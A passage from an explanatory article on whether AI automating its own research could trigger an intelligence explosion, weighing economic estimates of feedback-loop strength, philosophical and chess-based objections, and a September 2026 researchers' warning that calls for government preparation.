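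The capability estimate may be too high, even though it looks safer. Counting the effects of both software and computing power, the rate Tadepalli assumes would cut the human-only share of research by about 70% in six months. On Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude didn't lead fell by only about a quarter between February and August 2026. Using that slower rate in his formula, and changing nothing else, lowers the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 0.8, just below the threshold. The comparison is rough because the index covers one company for six months and relies on subjective ratings. Tadepalli couldn't base his estimate on the index because Anthropic published only total shares, not ratings for each task. But if progress on METR's tasks doesn't fully carry over to real research, premise 4 could still be true.

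The model also includes computing power only as a way to run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing power for experiments can't slow them down, although Whitfill and Wu's second calculation suggests it might slow them a lot. The model could also underestimate acceleration, because it treats an AI system with better research judgment than any person as only a more efficient one. It assumes that people always have some tasks left, so it can't show what would happen after full automation.

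Other estimates of the efficiency ratio are also close to the threshold. Tadepalli collects estimates including 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, all with wide ranges. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the ratio at 1 to 4 and concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research.

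### Why other estimates are lower or less definite

Naam is more sceptical in a September 2026 guest essay for the blog Noahpinion. He estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 10% to 20% of the threshold. If strength means how much further improvement each improvement brings, then at 20% a gain of 10 points would lead to another 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5. AI would speed up its own development, but the effect would quickly fade.

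Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human help. He doubts this would lead to runaway growth without a major conceptual breakthrough, because he expects diminishing returns to continue. He does expect superhuman performance in fields such as formal mathematics, where computers can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham with Whitfill, Wu and six others, takes a third approach. It breaks the loop into links and examines how much a change in one affects the next. In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill say the most uncertain link is the effect of better AI models on the speed of discovering better algorithms. They describe their estimates of the links as a first draft, and very loose.

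Their note lists several reasons why an acceleration might not last. Companies could run short of data, or of computing power for training models, running them or doing experiments. AI could also become better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and Whitfill don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and conclude that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

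Naam and Tadepalli reach different conclusions partly because they address different questions. Naam estimates how strong the loop is now, while people still direct most of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued and AI took over more and more tasks. The same loop can be weak now and strong later, because its strength depends on how much of the research effort AI supplies. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.7, and AI and people can replace each other freely. After A doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes 62% more research effort. Doubling AI's efficiency adds only 10% to the total effort if AI supplies 10% of it, so growth slows, but adds 90% if AI supplies 90%, so growth accelerates.

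Naam could therefore be right about 2026 even if Tadepalli's more favourable simulations are right about the 2030s. But the loop gets stronger only if AI keeps taking over research, including the kinds hardest to automate. The two also disagree about evidence, because Tadepalli's capability estimate relies on METR's tasks, which Naam considers much easier than real research.

### Objections from philosophy and from chess

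Thorstad argues that people who expect a singularity need unusually strong evidence and don't have it. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* (Harris, 2024) gives Thorstad's main reasons. Ideas get harder to find. Any of the several components that AI progress depends on could become a bottleneck. Physical and financial constraints tighten as technology advances. Exponential improvements in hardware have produced only linear gains in performance on problems such as chess, protein folding and weather forecasting.

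Thorstad's best-known evidence for the first reason is the 18-fold fall in research productivity in computer chips. This is strong evidence against the claim that chips improved with constant effort, which Bostrom relied on in his argument for an intelligence explosion. It is much weaker evidence against the loop itself, because the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold over the same period. If the number of AI researchers had risen in proportion, it would have grown far more than the 18-fold that the work required. Bottlenecks are a better objection in this case, since extra researchers can't make up for a factory that takes years to build.

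In the comments on Harris's summary, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI replied that standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can pay for more AI. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. They are one of his five reasons for doubt, and he asked for an argument strong enough to overcome all five. Another commenter argued that companies can often work around a bottleneck, for example by developing algorithms that need less data. A third asked what evidence, short of an intelligence explosion, could satisfy Thorstad.

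Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example is Alan Turing, who was somewhat more intelligent than the average person but far better at designing computers. Thorstad replies that one example shows only that the claim holds at some levels of intelligence, while a singularity requires it to hold at every level along the way. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they didn't design the first computer.

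Ord's mathematics supports the first of these points, because a singularity depends on the whole path of returns rather than on returns at any one level. But current returns, whether good or poor, don't prove what later returns will be, so doubters can't conclude from poor returns today that returns will stay poor.

The computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to make a more specific argument in a 2018 post for Princeton's centre for information technology policy. A chess player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64% of the time. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, although computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten suggests that progress in designing machines may follow the same pattern.

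If machine design is like chess, the rate of improvement depends on the logarithm of intelligence. A machine 1,000 times as intelligent as the first would improve its successor only three times as fast as a machine 10 times as intelligent would. Intelligence at time t would then grow roughly as t × log(t), which is barely faster than linear, and there would be no explosion. Felten finds the comparison with chess very plausible, though he doesn't claim to know that it holds, and he thinks those who predict an explosion have to show why it doesn't.

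Ord points out that the straight line is partly a result of the scale. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. Each extra 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so the same record shows chess programs' strength growing exponentially. As with Epoch's index, neither Elo nor strength is the natural unit.

Changing the unit doesn't fully answer Felten. If progress becomes infinite at a finite date on one of Ord's two scales, it does so on the other too, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite together. Whether that happens depends on how much a better machine speeds up the design of the next one, which chess ratings don't measure. Chess programs became stronger because people improved them and bought faster computers, not because the programs designed their successors. The estimate of 0.83 for research on chess software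 is more relevant, and it gives Felten some support because it is below the threshold of 1. But its range extends to 1.12, and most of the estimates for other kinds of AI are higher.

### The warning of September 2026

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included modern AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company employees signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

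The paper argues that only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more because companies can run many copies of an AI system at once. Those systems would help build better successors, which would enlarge the workforce again. According to the paper's official summary, "preliminary evidence" suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks. InfoCom reports that the researchers also describe how limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could stop the acceleration or prevent it from starting.

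The claim is about what could happen, so it is compatible with both Tadepalli's result and Naam's. The list of signatories shows that some people with access to the companies' internal work take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't provide a new measurement of β. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun, often named alongside Hinton and Bengio as a founder of modern AI, didn't take part.

The paper also uses a less demanding definition than most older writers did. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* quotes it as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. Ord gives the example of AI research that becomes ten times as fast and stays there, which would bring a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve. By Amdahl's law,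 machines would still have to shorten steps that make up at least 90% of the time behind each advance, including training and experiments, to achieve a tenfold gain.

Because an explosion could leave governments little time to react, the researchers want them to prepare before anyone knows whether one is coming. They propose placing auditors inside the leading companies, limiting how fast capabilities may grow and drawing up emergency plans. Companies would also have to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their systems are improving, which could supply some of the missing data. Tadepalli most wants better figures on efficiency, Ord suggests companies report how long each generation takes to build, and Cunningham and his colleagues have published a list of facts they want companies to release.
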